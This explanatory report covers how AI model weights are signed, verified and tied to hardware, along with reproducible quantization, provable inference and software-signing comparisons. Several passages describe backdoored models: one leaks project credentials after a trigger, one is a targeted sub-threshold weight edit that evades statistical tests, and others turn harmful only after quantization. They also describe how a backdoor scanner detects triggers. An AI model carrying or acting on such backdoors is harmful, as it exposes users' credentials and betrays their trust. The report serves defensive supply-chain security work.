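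Developers who want to restrict customers on the customers' own servers need to keep the weights encrypted. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) describes one design, the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM) from the company OPAQUE. The customer receives encrypted weights and has to obtain the decryption key from a service called a key broker. The procedure is:

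1. The protected program on the customer's server requests a single-use challenge from the broker.
2. The processor, and if necessary the GPU, produces a signed attestation that includes the challenge and a measurement of the program.
3. The broker checks that the attestation is genuine and recent and that it meets the developer's conditions.
4. If it does, the broker encrypts the key so that only that program can use it. Otherwise the customer gets no key.

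A modified loader would have a different measurement, so the broker would refuse it. An ordinary load gate can't stop a modified loader, because a user who disables the gate already has readable weights. OPAQUE's Imran Siddique says that, unlike other confidential computing, this approach protects "the model from the customer".

OPAQUE reports running the exchange on an Nvidia H100 GPU and on AMD and Intel servers. The public demonstration is weaker evidence of security because it runs both sides in one ordinary Python process with made-up attestations. All 91 tests in the public suite use synthetic certificates and skip cryptographic verification of the GPU. The tests show that the program follows its own rules, but not that a particular server is secure. The broker also cannot recognize an attacker who has extracted a genuine signing key from the hardware, and researchers have demonstrated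 physical attacks on such chips. WCM is no use for a model whose weights are already public.

### Strict defaults and local models

A loader could refuse unsigned files unless the user changed a setting. Most people keep default settings, so this would protect users who never think about signatures. Deleting a signature would no longer help an attacker, and developers would have a reason to sign their models.

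However, strict defaults would interfere with the main purpose of programs such as llama.cpp and Ollama, which is to let people run the models they choose. Someone testing 10 versions of a fine-tune in an afternoon would have to sign or approve each one. If the only alternative were to turn off verification completely, many users would do so and lose protection for official models too.

A default list of trusted signers would also give the loader's maintainers influence over which developers' models are easy to run. Keyless signing requires little from a small developer, but a valid signature is not enough to get the developer onto the default list. Users should therefore be able to add signers without asking the maintainers.

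The right default depends on how the program gets its models. A company's production server usually runs a few models chosen in advance, so refusing everything else causes little trouble. On a personal computer, it makes more sense to let users approve individual files by digest while still requiring the expected signature on official models. Approving one fine-tune then doesn't disable the checks on other files.

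In *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*, Scovetta (2026) announced a joint paper by Microsoft and NVIDIA on October 16. According to Help Net Security, the paper advises companies to "establish provenance before behavior", using cryptographic signatures to confirm that they received the file the developer published. The paper allows for unsigned models, but says companies should record the integrity of these models as an open risk.

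This order matters because tests of a model's behaviour cannot identify the file. Test results can also be attributed to the wrong model if someone replaces the file between testing and deployment. The company can prevent this, even for an unsigned model, by recording the tested file's digest and requiring the same digest on its servers.

Recording a risk is more practical than banning every unsigned model, but does not reduce the risk by itself. Someone has to decide where the model may run, which data it may access and who will look for a signed copy. Otherwise the risk may stay unresolved for as long as the company uses the model.

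Further testing also would not establish whether a company's copy of a model matches the original. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* reports that on December 1 NVIDIA released Model Risk Bench, a set of tools for evaluating models and training them to behave more safely. A good result would make the company more confident in how its copy behaves. To find out whether the copy matches the original, the company could get a signed release or ask the developer to confirm the digest through a separate channel.

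## Does a signature on the original weights cover a quantized copy?

A signature on the original weights cannot cover a quantized copy, because quantization writes a new file with different bytes. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 15 GB at 16 bits per weight. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) examines a copy of one such model, Mistral-7B, that uses about 4 bits per weight and takes up 4.4 GB. The two files have unrelated digests, so the developer's signature fails on the quantized copy whether or not anyone has tampered with it.

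Many people who run models on their own computers use quantized copies, which are usually made by someone other than the developer. A user can verify the signature on the original release, but then loads a different file, which the developer may never have seen.

### Block quantization

The common 4-bit formats in llama.cpp divide the weights into superblocks of 256, and each superblock into smaller blocks. The file stores a scale for each block and a 4-bit integer code for each weight. A weight is roughly its code times the scale. With a scale of 0.02, codes 5 and 6 stand for 0.10 and 0.12, so a weight of 0.113 becomes 0.12. The quantization program searches for the scale that gives the smallest total error in the block. It can give some weights more influence on this choice with an importance matrix (imatrix), a file of statistics that the converter collects by running the model on sample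 text.

### What the converter's signature proves

The Coalition for Secure AI says that producers must sign every model they derive from another, including quantized ones. A converter's signature on the copy proves who released it and that nobody has changed it since. It does not prove that the copy came from the signed original, because a converter who adds a backdoor during quantization can also sign the result.

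The coalition distinguishes a claim about a file's digest from a claim about its provenance, meaning the process and inputs that produced the file. A signed provenance claim is more useful, and the coalition says the OMS library is intended to support such claims in future. But until someone checks the claim, the user has to trust the converter.

To check it, a verifier can repeat the conversion and compare digests. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, write the conversion as

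Q = T(W, θ, C, M; E)

Q is the quantized copy and W is the source weights. The recipe θ gives the number format of each tensor, C is the imatrix, and M is the tokenizer, chat template and other metadata. E is the environment, meaning the release of the quantization program, the compiler and its settings, and the type of processor. A verifier who knows W, θ, C, M and E can compute a new copy Q′ and accept Q if H(Q′) = H(Q).

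### How many converters disclose enough?

Liu and Tsai took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026. Two contained no GGUF weights, which left 198 repositories from 61 publishers. The researchers scored one file from each, where possible the popular 4-bit version called Q4_K_M. They downloaded only the first 8 to 16 MB, which holds the file's metadata, and also searched the model cards, the documentation pages on the hub. To pass, a repository had to disclose four inputs:

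- the source weights at full precision
- the quantization program and its version
- the imatrix, if the converter used one
- the environment in which the converter built and ran the program

None of the 198 files passed. GGUF has no standard field for the program's version or the environment, so no file could have passed on its metadata alone. Nineteen model cards listed the llama.cpp release, and 18 of these came from two publishers' standard templates. One card listed some build settings, but no card listed the compiler, the processor type or the floating-point setting that mattered most.

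The other inputs, the source weights and any imatrix, were easier to find and were available for 148 repositories (75%). This is an upper estimate, because it counts the weights of the declared base model even when the quantized file came from a fine-tune. If the repository itself has to contain a full-precision GGUF file, the number falls to 111 (56%).

The rule is strict. For 44 of the 198 files, including those in the simpler 8-bit format Q8_0, the study does not show that the environment affects the output. A verifier can also guess the unrecorded settings, and if the digests then match, the missing record does not matter.

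### The rebuilding trial

Liu and Tsai tested whether better records would help by trying to rebuild eight files from four of the repositories. All four belong to the publisher bartowski, who provides the full-precision file and the imatrix and names the llama.cpp release. The table shows how many files they rebuilt bit for bit on an x86 computer.

| Files | Using the model card alone | With two more settings |
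|---|---|---|
| Q4_K_M, three Qwen3.5 models | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Q8_0, three Qwen3.5 models | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Q4_K_M, Qwen2.5-7B | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Q8_0, Qwen2.5-7B | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| **Total** | **1 of 8** | **7 of 8** |

One missing setting was the recipe, which gives the format of each tensor. "Q4_K_M" is the name of a preset, but the publisher had kept some tensors of the Qwen3.5 models at higher precision than the preset does. For the smallest model, the researchers could rebuild all 23 available quantized versions from the full recipe, but none from the preset name alone. The model card omits the recipe, but a verifier can copy it from the header of any GGUF file, which lists each tensor's format.

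The other setting was floating-point contraction, a compiler option. On x86, recent llama.cpp releases leave contraction off in the quantization code by default, so the researchers only had to add the recipe. On arm64, the processor type in Apple's recent computers, they had to turn contraction off themselves, and they then matched five of the eight files. Two more failed only because the two processor types store different codes for all-zero blocks, although the resulting weights are equal.

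The result of 0 out of 198 therefore measures what converters record, not whether the files can be reproduced. Anyone willing to guess the environment could rebuild at least three of them. The true number is unknown, and the trial is a poor guide to it because bartowski discloses more than most publishers. Liu and Tsai also rebuilt two files of an IBM Granite model, but these came from bartowski too.

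The one failure came from an older llama.cpp release, which adapts the quantization code to the processor of the machine that compiles it. The researchers tried six combinations of compiler, processor and settings, and the best matched 170 of the file's 339 tensors. For a smaller model from the same release, four rebuilds with no tampering gave three different results, none of which matched the published file.

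Recomputing an imatrix from the same sample text and with the same release as the publisher also failed to reproduce the original. None of the 186 entries were identical. The typical difference was only about 0.005%, but quantizing with the new imatrix changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors. A converter therefore has to publish the imatrix itself, not just a description of how to make it.

The trial compared digests of tensors instead of whole files, partly because the quantization program writes the imatrix's path on the converter's disk into the metadata. Tensor digests do not cover the chat template or tokenizer, so a full check must also compare these with the developer's release.

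### How a compiler setting changes the weights

Computers round the result of each floating-point operation. Many processors can calculate a × b + c in a single step, which rounds once instead of twice. Contraction is a compiler's use of this shortcut. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and calculates 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60. It gets 0.01 if it first rounds the product to 5.61, and 0.00880 if it does the calculation in a single step.

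During quantization, such a difference can decide which of two almost equally good scales the program chooses, and a different scale can change the codes in that block. Liu and Tsai quantized a 1.5-billion-parameter model in four formats on an Apple computer and an x86 computer. Each machine produced the same file on all ten runs, but the two machines' files matched only in Q8_0, which does not search for scales. With contraction off, the files matched in all four formats.

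The developer of ggufpacker, a tool for reproducible quantization, had already found this cause and proposed in July 2026 that llama.cpp turn contraction off in its quantization code. The proposal was still open in September. Liu and Tsai measured the proposed change's effect on perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next word, where lower is better. Perplexity rose from 10.744 to 10.750, or 0.06%, which is too small to distinguish from chance. They tested only one model in one format, but there is no obvious reason to expect a larger increase with other models or formats, since contraction changes only how the program rounds.

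A new default would help only with files that converters make after the change. To check an older file, a verifier would still need to match the original build.

### Why a close match is not enough

A verifier who cannot reproduce the environment could accept any copy close enough to a rebuild. In the Q4_K_M copy of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, contraction changed 0.22% of the weights, typically by 0.014 standard deviations. Changing a code by one step typically moves a weight by 0.27 standard deviations, about 20 times as much, so random tampering should be detectable.

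Liu and Tsai tested this by counting the weights that differed by more than 0.1 standard deviations. When the verifier knew which two environments to compare, the count revealed random changes to as few as 0.02% of the weights in this format. A verifier who does not know the converter's environment has to set a higher limit, to allow for larger differences between honest conversions. An attacker could then change almost 0.2% of the weights, or about 2 million in this model, without exceeding that limit.

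A targeted attack needs far fewer changes. The researchers altered the stored numbers for a single word, keeping every change below the threshold. The model then completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and none of their statistical tests detected the edit. The attack succeeded on two of three prompts, which is enough to rule out these tests as a defence against a dishonest converter. Rebuilding the quantized copy exactly would expose any of these edits.

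Rebuilding a random part of the file saves work but has a similar weakness. If an attacker has altered m of N superblocks and the verifier checks k of them, the chance of finding at least one altered superblock is

P = 1 − C(N − m, k) / C(N, k) ≈ 1 − e^(−km/N)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, and the approximation holds when k is a small part of N. A 7-billion-parameter model has about 27 million superblocks. To have a 95% chance of finding 100 altered ones, the verifier has to check about 810,000. If the attacker altered only one, the verifier has to check 95% of the file.

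A quantized copy can be unsafe even if it exactly matches one rebuilt from the signed weights. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) describes models whose harmful behaviour is hidden at full precision and appears only after GGUF quantization. An honest rebuild would reproduce that behaviour.

### Reproducible builds in Debian

Debian, a volunteer-run Linux distribution, has worked on the same problem with ordinary programs for more than a decade. Its source code is public, but most users install compiled packages and cannot tell whether these match the source. *reproduce.debian.net* (Levsen, 2026) explains that a build is reproducible if anyone with the same source, build environment and instructions can recreate identical files.

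According to Reproducible Builds' *Recording the build environment*, developers can either stop the environment from affecting the output or record it. Debian's build servers record it for each package in a .buildinfo file, which is usually signed. Levsen's service uses these files to rebuild the packages that Debian distributes. By May 2026, it had reproduced 97.2% of the x86 packages and 97.7% of the arm64 packages in forky, the next Debian release.

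Debian also began to enforce reproducibility that month. In *bits from the release team*, Gevers (2026) announced that Debian's software now keeps a new package out of the upcoming release if nobody can reproduce it, and does the same for an existing package that stops being reproducible. In a reply, *Re: bits from the release team* (2026), Gevers allowed for exceptions and distinguished this check from Debian's older stress tests, which deliberately vary the environment. Gevers argues that what matters to users is whether someone can reproduce the files they actually install.

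Debian's 97% measures successful rebuilds and Liu and Tsai's 0% measures complete records, so the two figures are not directly comparable. The rebuilding trial is a closer comparison, but it covered only a few files from an unusually open publisher.

Part of Debian's method does not carry over to quantization. Levsen says builds most often differ because of timestamps and build directory names, which tools can remove or standardize. Quantized files differ in the weights themselves. Converters can still turn contraction off or record the environment. But Debian can refuse a package that fails, whereas anyone can upload a quantized model to Hugging Face without a build record.

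### What should a signed conversion record contain?

Liu and Tsai propose that the converter sign a record of every input to the conversion. Independent rebuilders would then repeat the conversion and publish signed results in a transparency log, where users could look them up instead of redoing the conversion themselves. A single honest rebuilder could expose a bad copy if users or their software checked the log.

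An ordinary OMS manifest can list both a quantized file and an imatrix, but it does not record that the converter used the imatrix to make the quantized file.

The nearest published proposal is *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Anyone can submit a draft, and no IETF group has adopted this one. The March version expired on October 2, 2026, although Liu and Tsai cite an August revision. Sharif proposes a chain of signed records that runs from the training data through the weights and the quantized copy to each answer the model gives. Each record contains the digest of the one before it.

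The table compares the contents that a conversion record needs with the quantization record in Sharif's March draft.

| Contents | Why a verifier needs it | In the draft? |
|---|---|---|
| Digest of the source weights | Connects the copy to the signed original | Yes |
| Number format of every tensor | The preset's name does not determine it | Only the preset's name |
| Digest of the imatrix | A recomputed imatrix gives different weights | No |
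| Program release, compiler settings and processor type | They can change the stored bytes | Only the program's name, release and digest |
| Digests of the source's tokenizer and chat template | The converter may have edited them | No |
| Digest of the finished file | Identifies the copy | Yes |

The program's digest is useful if the converter ran a public build that the verifier can also download. If the converter compiled its program privately, the digest does not help anyone build an equivalent program.

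Sharif's draft also lists each layer's quantization error and recommends rejecting copies with unusually large errors. This check would catch crude tampering but probably not Liu and Tsai's edit to a single word. It would also miss models like those of Egashira and colleagues, because honestly quantizing such a model need not produce unusual errors. Sharif lists this kind of attack among the threats the draft addresses.

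The record also has to cover an earlier step. Developers often release weights as safetensors files, which the converter turns into a full-precision GGUF file before quantizing it. Liu and Tsai's trial started from that GGUF file, which the developer had not signed. For one model, they also repeated the conversion from safetensors and got an identical file, so a complete chain from the developer's weights seems feasible.

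Some other quantization methods run on GPUs and may not give identical results on different machines. For these, Liu and Tsai suggest hardware attestation, which Tinfoil uses for its servers, to show which program made the copy and from which inputs.

Users can avoid relying on a converter by verifying the original release and quantizing it themselves, though the download is more than three times as large. Developers could make this simpler by quantizing their own models and signing the results, at least in the most popular formats.

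### Fine-tunes and merged models

A fine-tuned model also needs its own signature. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends that organizations eventually chain these signatures, so that each model's record points to the models it came from. At present, users mostly rely on a Hugging Face field that names the base model. Bin Adil and Aamir note that this field is optional and unverified. They cite a study that found that more than 60% of the models on the site have no documented parent.

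A fine-tuning run is harder to repeat than a quantization because training sums long lists of numbers on GPUs, and rounding makes the total depend on the order of addition. According to *OPEN-1B* (2026), software settings can fix the order on one kind of machine, but the result still differs on other hardware. The project fixed the order across machines and released a model whose training anyone can replay, one step at a time, on a single ordinary computer. Replaying every step would still take about as much computation as the original training, so most auditors would probably check only a sample.

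*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) replaces the replay with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a calculation followed stated rules without revealing private data. The trainer publishes the proof with digests of the starting weights, the dataset and the final model. A signature on the starting weights could then support a claim about the fine-tuned model, even if the training data stayed secret.

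A merged model combines the weights of several parent models, often as a weighted average such as 0.6A + 0.4B. None of the parents' signatures covers the result. A merge should be easier to repeat than a training run because it is a short calculation. A record of the merge would need to include each parent's digest, the merging method, the proportions, any random seed and the software version.

When no record exists, Bin Adil and Aamir's tool can estimate a model's parents by comparing samples of the weights. In a test on 15 models, it identified the correct parent in all 13 cases where the parent was among the candidates and made no false matches. For one merge, it recovered the proportions to within 0.011 of the published values. The 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B had a similarity of 0.998 to its original, on a scale where 1 means the sampled weights point in exactly the same direction. That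 score would barely change if someone altered a few thousand weights, so the tool can help settle a dispute about a model's origin but cannot replace a digest in a load gate.

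## What can still be wrong with a correctly signed model?

A model can pass every check at load time and still be harmful. The developer may have built in a backdoor, an intruder may have signed the files from the developer's account, or the signer may be an impostor with a similar name. A signature algorithm that was secure at release can also weaken while the model is still in use.

### Backdoors that the signer publishes

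ProjectDiscovery made a backdoored copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that leaked a project's credentials after encountering its trigger. The copy would fail a check against a signature on Alibaba's original. But a backdoored model would have had a valid signature if ProjectDiscovery had signed the copy under its own name, or if Alibaba had built the same backdoor into the original before signing it. ProjectDiscovery ran its copy through Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding tool, and concluded that "almost nothing you run today would notice" such a backdoor, Help Net Security reports.

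A backdoor can also be small. Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe created one by changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters, in an experiment that Help Net Security also describes. The changes were in a built-in memory that some newer models use to recall what they learned.

A signature ties a harmful file to whoever released it, so a developer can't easily disown a backdoor found later. The signature may clear a developer whose model someone else altered, but it is evidence against a developer who released a harmful one. The Coalition for Secure AI's claim that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability" is therefore doubtful.

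Signing also gives testers a fixed file to examine. If a laboratory finds a backdoor in a signed release, companies can search their servers for files with the same digest. Even when the laboratory finds nothing, users know that the result applies to the bytes they run.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents research towards a scanner for such files. According to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026), the scanner first gets the model to reproduce text it has memorized, because backdoored models tend to leak the examples used to poison them. It then picks out suspicious phrases and scores their effect on the model. A trigger draws the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and makes its output much less random. Partial versions of the trigger often work too, which gives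 the scanner another signal. The scanner outputs a ranked list of possible triggers, and the user needs no prior knowledge of the backdoor.

The scanner works best on backdoors that always produce the same output. A backdoor that leaks whatever credentials it finds would produce different output in each project, so it may be harder to detect. Microsoft does not present the scanner as a complete solution. In their joint paper on open-weight models, Microsoft and NVIDIA also recommend controls that a company can update quickly, such as output filters and limits on what the model can access.

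### Stolen accounts and altered pipelines

An honest developer can release a bad signed model if an intruder controls the signing account or the servers that prepare the release. In the SolarWinds incident, intruders altered the company's software inside its build system, and the company then signed the result as usual. The Coalition for Secure AI cites this incident when warning that long-lived signing keys can leak, but it is a poor example of that risk. The short-lived certificates that the coalition describes as an emerging standard would not have stopped the intruders.

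Short-lived certificates do help against a stolen account if the company watches the transparency log. Verification programs reject a keyless signature that lacks proof of a log entry, so the intruder has to create a public entry under the stolen identity. The company can look for such entries with a monitoring program, which repeats these steps:

1. It reads the new entries in the log.
2. It selects those with the company's signer identities.
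3. It compares their digests with the company's own record of what it has signed.
4. It alerts someone to any entry that is missing from that record.

If an intruder signs an altered model in a company's name, a monitor that checks the public signature log hourly will raise an alert within an hour. Without a monitor, the entry may go unnoticed for years. Outsiders can search the log, but they cannot tell the intruder's entry from a genuine one because only the company knows which models it meant to sign. Abandoned projects are especially exposed because nobody is left to notice a new signature.

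The alert comes after the model is signed, so some users may already have loaded it, and the company still has to warn them. A developer who signs with a bare key gets no alert. Verification with a bare key requires no log entry, so someone who steals the key can sign models without leaving a public trace.

Monitoring also misses a model that an intruder alters before the company's own release job signs it. The log then has a single entry, from the right identity and at the expected time. To reduce this risk, the coalition recommends one signed record at the end of training and another at publication. If the digests in the two records differ and no documented step, such as a format conversion, explains the difference, someone may have changed the model in between.

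When a build server uses keyless signing, an intruder who controls the release job can request a login token in the job's name and receive a genuine certificate without attacking Sigstore. The coalition is therefore too optimistic about this setup when it argues that attackers who want to hide their involvement have to compromise both the system that produces the model and the system used to sign it. Using separate machines and identities for training and publication makes the attack harder.

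### Lookalike publishers

In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that finds and removes personal information in text. An account named Open-OSS then published a fake version on Hugging Face under the same name, with a nearly identical description. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the fake reached the top of the site's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads within 18 hours. The attackers may have inflated that number to make the model look trustworthy. The fake version included a script that installed malware on Windows computers to steal browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. Hugging Face has since disabled access to the fake model.

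The attackers could easily have added a valid signature through Sigstore, and a loader that accepts any signer would have reported success. A loader that required OpenAI's identity would have rejected the fake, but the user would have had to configure that requirement. The Coalition for Secure AI argues that if a producer signs all its models, nobody else can pass off a model as that producer's. This is true only for users who know that the producer signs everything and whose software requires the producer's signature.

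Even a strict load gate might have come too late in this case, because the instructions told users to run the script, which could start the malware before any loader opened the weights. Users therefore have to verify the whole release before running any part of it. The script also fetched its commands from a public website, so the attackers could switch to different malware without editing the repository or invalidating a signature over the script.

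Six more repositories, all under one account, contained a similar script. Most had names that suggested quantized, merged or fine-tuned versions of well-known models. Users don't expect such copies to carry the original developer's signature, so a missing one would not have warned them.

An account name can also pass to a new owner. If a developer deletes an account and the hub lets someone else register the name, old links and download scripts may lead to the new owner's files. A signature helps if the signer identity is separate from the hub account, as with a company email address. But if the company later lets its domain name expire, whoever buys the domain can recreate the address and may be able to sign with it. Setting an end date for each signer in the trust policy would limit the damage.

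### Ageing signature algorithms

Developers who sign OMS releases with their own keys use elliptic curves standardized by NIST, the US standards agency. With publicly known methods, an ordinary computer cannot work out a private key from its public key in any practical amount of time. A large enough quantum computer could do so with Shor's algorithm, and its owner could then sign as any developer whose public key was available.

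The digests in a manifest would withstand quantum computers better than the signature would. The best known quantum search reduces the work of finding a SHA-256 match from about 2^256 steps to about 2^128, which is still too many to carry out. A developer could therefore sign the same manifest again with a newer algorithm, without rehashing the weights.

Once a signature algorithm is broken, a verifier can't distinguish an old signature from a new forgery. The date in a log entry doesn't solve this, because Sigstore's own services also sign with elliptic curves and an attacker could forge their records too. A digest that the user saved before the break would still identify the right file.

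Newer signature algorithms may have undiscovered weaknesses. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that researchers using the company's Claude Mythos Preview model found an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The attack does not currently affect any production system. A developer can reduce this risk by signing each model with both an elliptic-curve and a post-quantum algorithm. If the verifier requires both signatures, an attacker has to break both algorithms.

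### Signed claims

The Coalition for Secure AI proposes treating a signature as a particular party's claim, which the user may or may not believe. It distinguishes three kinds of claim.

| Kind | What identity A claims | What the user still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Model X has this digest | That A's model is harmless |
| Provenance | Process P produced model X from inputs I | That A described the process truthfully |
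| Property | Model X has property P, such as a test score | That A ran a suitable test and reported it honestly |

The user first decides whether to trust the signer for this kind of claim, then verifies the signature and checks the contents against a written policy. The policy can also contain rules that no signature covers, such as a ban on pickle files. If a claim turns out to be false, the user trusts the signer less.

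Different parties can make claims about the same model. A bank might trust the developer's claims about the digest and the training data, but accept safety results only from an outside laboratory.

Of the four failures, the scheme protects best against lookalikes, because it gives no weight to claims from unknown identities. It protects against a hidden backdoor only if someone finds the backdoor and traces it to the signer. A signer who loses users' trust can return under a new name, so users have to treat new identities with caution. A stolen account keeps its owner's reputation until someone discovers the theft.

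The coalition expects organizations to adopt the scheme gradually, first signing files, then linking each model's signature to those of the models it came from, and finally having software check detailed claims against a policy. The coalition also says systems will need a fallback for models that lack some claims, but should not use it when the policy requires the missing claims.

### Models on someone else's server

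Customers of a hosted model receive only its replies, so they have no weights to verify. The provider might substitute a cheaper model, or an attacker might alter the reply on its way back. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models’ Identities* (2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that customers cannot currently check for either.

In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype built with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. It uses a zkSNARK, a short cryptographic proof that a calculation was done correctly, which does not reveal the secret numbers involved. The procedure is:

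1. The provider computes a commitment to the model, a value that fixes the weights without disclosing them, and publishes it.
2. The customer sends a prompt and receives a reply.
3. The provider generates a proof that the committed weights produce that reply from that prompt.
4. The customer checks the proof against the commitment, the prompt and the reply.

The commitment has the same weakness as a public key copied from a download page. Ticong points out in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that customers need to get the commitment from a trusted party other than the service they are checking. A developer could meet this need by signing it.

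Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with about 400 billion parameters, roughly 17 billion of which are active for each token (a word or piece of a word). Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) lists the costs.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Proving speed on one H100 GPU with 24 CPU cores | About 110 tokens per second |
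| Size of the proof for a 1,024-token request | 18.78 MB |
| Time to check a proof | 17 seconds on 24 CPU threads, 21 seconds on one |
| Preparing the commitment | 39 minutes, for about 16 million requests |
| Size of the commitment | 6.5 MB |
| GPU time compared with vLLM | About 72 times as much, or 94 times at the heaviest load |

At 110 tokens per second, a 1,024-token request takes about 9 seconds to prove. A single GPU would need nearly five years to prove 16 million such requests, so renewing the commitment adds negligible work. The obstacle is the proofs themselves, because a provider that proved every reply would need dozens of times as many GPUs, and each customer would have to download almost 19 MB to check a few pages of text. Proving a random sample of replies would take less computation, as long as the provider has to commit to each reply before learning whether the customer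 will ask for a proof.

FlashProve is still more than 5,000 times as fast as VerInf, an earlier system. VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). That is about 0.02 tokens per second.

The prototype handles at most 1,024 tokens of context and works only with mixture-of-experts models, which use part of the network for each token. It hides the weights but not the model's architecture, and according to Infobae, Anthropic warns that how long a proof takes to generate could leak information about the weights. Anthropic used a 4-bit version of Maverick published by a third party, so the commitment identifies that quantized copy, and a customer would need separate evidence that it came from Meta's weights.

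A larger difficulty is that the proof covers a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic and always chooses the highest-scoring token. Commercial services normally use floating-point arithmetic and often choose tokens at random. Anthropic compared 192 replies from ordinary floating-point inference with the whole-number version, and Ticong reports that none matched that version's top choice at every position. A provider therefore could not add exact proofs without changing its existing service. FlashProve also has a setting that tolerates some differences, but passing that check does not establish how the provider generated the text.

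Customers also need to know which tokens a proof covers. The main benchmark checked only one generated token per request, which would leave the rest of a reply unverified. Checking every token made no measurable difference to speed, so customers have little reason to accept a proof that covers only some of them.

Anthropic used the proof assistant Lean to prove the protocol's security properties and wrote a slow verifier in Lean. The fast C++ verifier has no such guarantee, although the two verifiers gave the same result on every test proof. Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code match exactly, according to Help Net Security.

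*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a follow-up by an independent researcher, tries to remove the restrictions on arithmetic and random sampling. Calibration on five models produced no false rejections in about 3.8 million checks. Proving is still slow, as one proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds on a GPU. Song has not yet completed the argument that the newest version of the prover keeps the weights secret.

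Methods with less overhead give weaker guarantees. *TOPLOC* makes a fingerprint of the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it calculates while producing a reply. The fingerprint takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, or about 8 KB for 1,024 tokens, which is less than a two-thousandth of the size of a FlashProve proof. In tests, it detected every change to the model, prompt or numerical precision, with no false alarms. But the checker has to run the model to compare activations, so the method suits open-weight models better than secret ones. The comparison also has to tolerate small rounding differences between machines, so a carefully targeted edit to the weights might go undetected. Hardware attestation, which Tinfoil uses, avoids most of the overhead of a cryptographic proof, but the customer has to trust the processor's maker.

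## How are software releases signed and checked, and what do model releases lack?

Software distributors began signing releases decades before AI developers did, and some of their systems now check every download automatically. The table compares six of these systems with OMS, the format for signing models.

| Release | Signed content | Signer | Source of trusted keys | Default check | Old or revoked releases |
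|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debian packages | An index of digests | Debian's archive | Installed with the system | The installer | The index can expire |
| Java libraries on Maven Central | Each file | The publisher | The user, often from a key server | Only at upload | Keys can expire, which helps only users who check |
| Windows programs | The program file | The publisher | Built into Windows | Windows, mainly for downloads and drivers | Revoked certificates and a driver blocklist |
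| Mac apps | The files in the app | The developer | Built into macOS | macOS, when the user first opens a download | Apple can revoke a certificate or block one app |
| Container images | The digest of the image's manifest | The publisher | The administrator | None | The administrator has to change the rules |
| Python packages on PyPI | Each file | Usually an automated release job | Sigstore, plus a publisher name that the user expects | Only at upload | Maintainers can mark a release as withdrawn |
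| Models signed with OMS | A manifest of digests | The developer | The user | None | Nothing built in |

All seven detect changes made to a file after signing. They differ more in whether some program already has the expected signer's identity and runs the check automatically.

### Debian's signed index

APT, Debian's package manager, downloads software from an archive and installs it. Debian's *apt-secure* explains how a package gets from its maintainer to the user:

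1. The maintainer signs the package and uploads it. The archive accepts only keys on Debian's list of maintainers, who confirm each other's identities.
2. The archive verifies the maintainer's signature and then removes it.
3. The archive adds the package's checksum to an index file named Packages.
4. It lists the checksums of all the Packages files in a Release file and signs that file with its own key.
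5. On the user's computer, APT verifies the signature on the Release file, then uses the checksums to verify the index and the package.

A single signed file can therefore cover tens of thousands of packages. A new Debian installation includes the archive's keys, so users need to manage keys only if they add other archives.

By default, APT refuses to download from an archive with an unsigned Release file. If an archive was previously signed but no longer is, APT stops with an error even when the user has allowed unsigned archives, unless the user also changes a second setting. Deleting the signature therefore doesn't help an attacker get past APT, but it would get them past a model loader that verifies signatures only when they are present.

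Debian says the system offers no defence if someone takes over the master server or steals the archive's key. It also notes that users who trust an archive are trusting its maintainers, and that a package can still contain malicious code.

### The signed checksum file

Many software projects use a simpler version of the same idea. Ubuntu, a Linux distribution, lists the SHA-256 digest of each installation image in a file named SHA256SUMS. A second file, SHA256SUMS.gpg, contains a detached PGP signature of that list.

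An OMS signature has almost the same structure: it is a signed list of file names and digests. But OMS verification fails if someone has added a file that is not on the list, whereas the usual command for checking a SHA256SUMS file ignores it. OMS also checks the signature and the digests with one command, while a checksum file requires two programs, and users can easily forget the one that verifies the signature.

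Even with these improvements, a signed model lacks the protection that a Debian package has. APT checks packages automatically and already has the right key. Someone who downloads a signed model has to install a verification program, find out which identity should have signed it, and remember to run the check. Someone who downloads an Ubuntu image by hand is in much the same position.

NVIDIA's model catalog comes closest to Debian's arrangement because NVIDIA signs every model in it, but the catalog has no installer that verifies those signatures.

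### Checks by Windows and macOS

Windows programs and Mac apps often come straight from the companies that make them, so no single archive could sign them all. Microsoft and Apple instead build trusted root certificates into the operating system.

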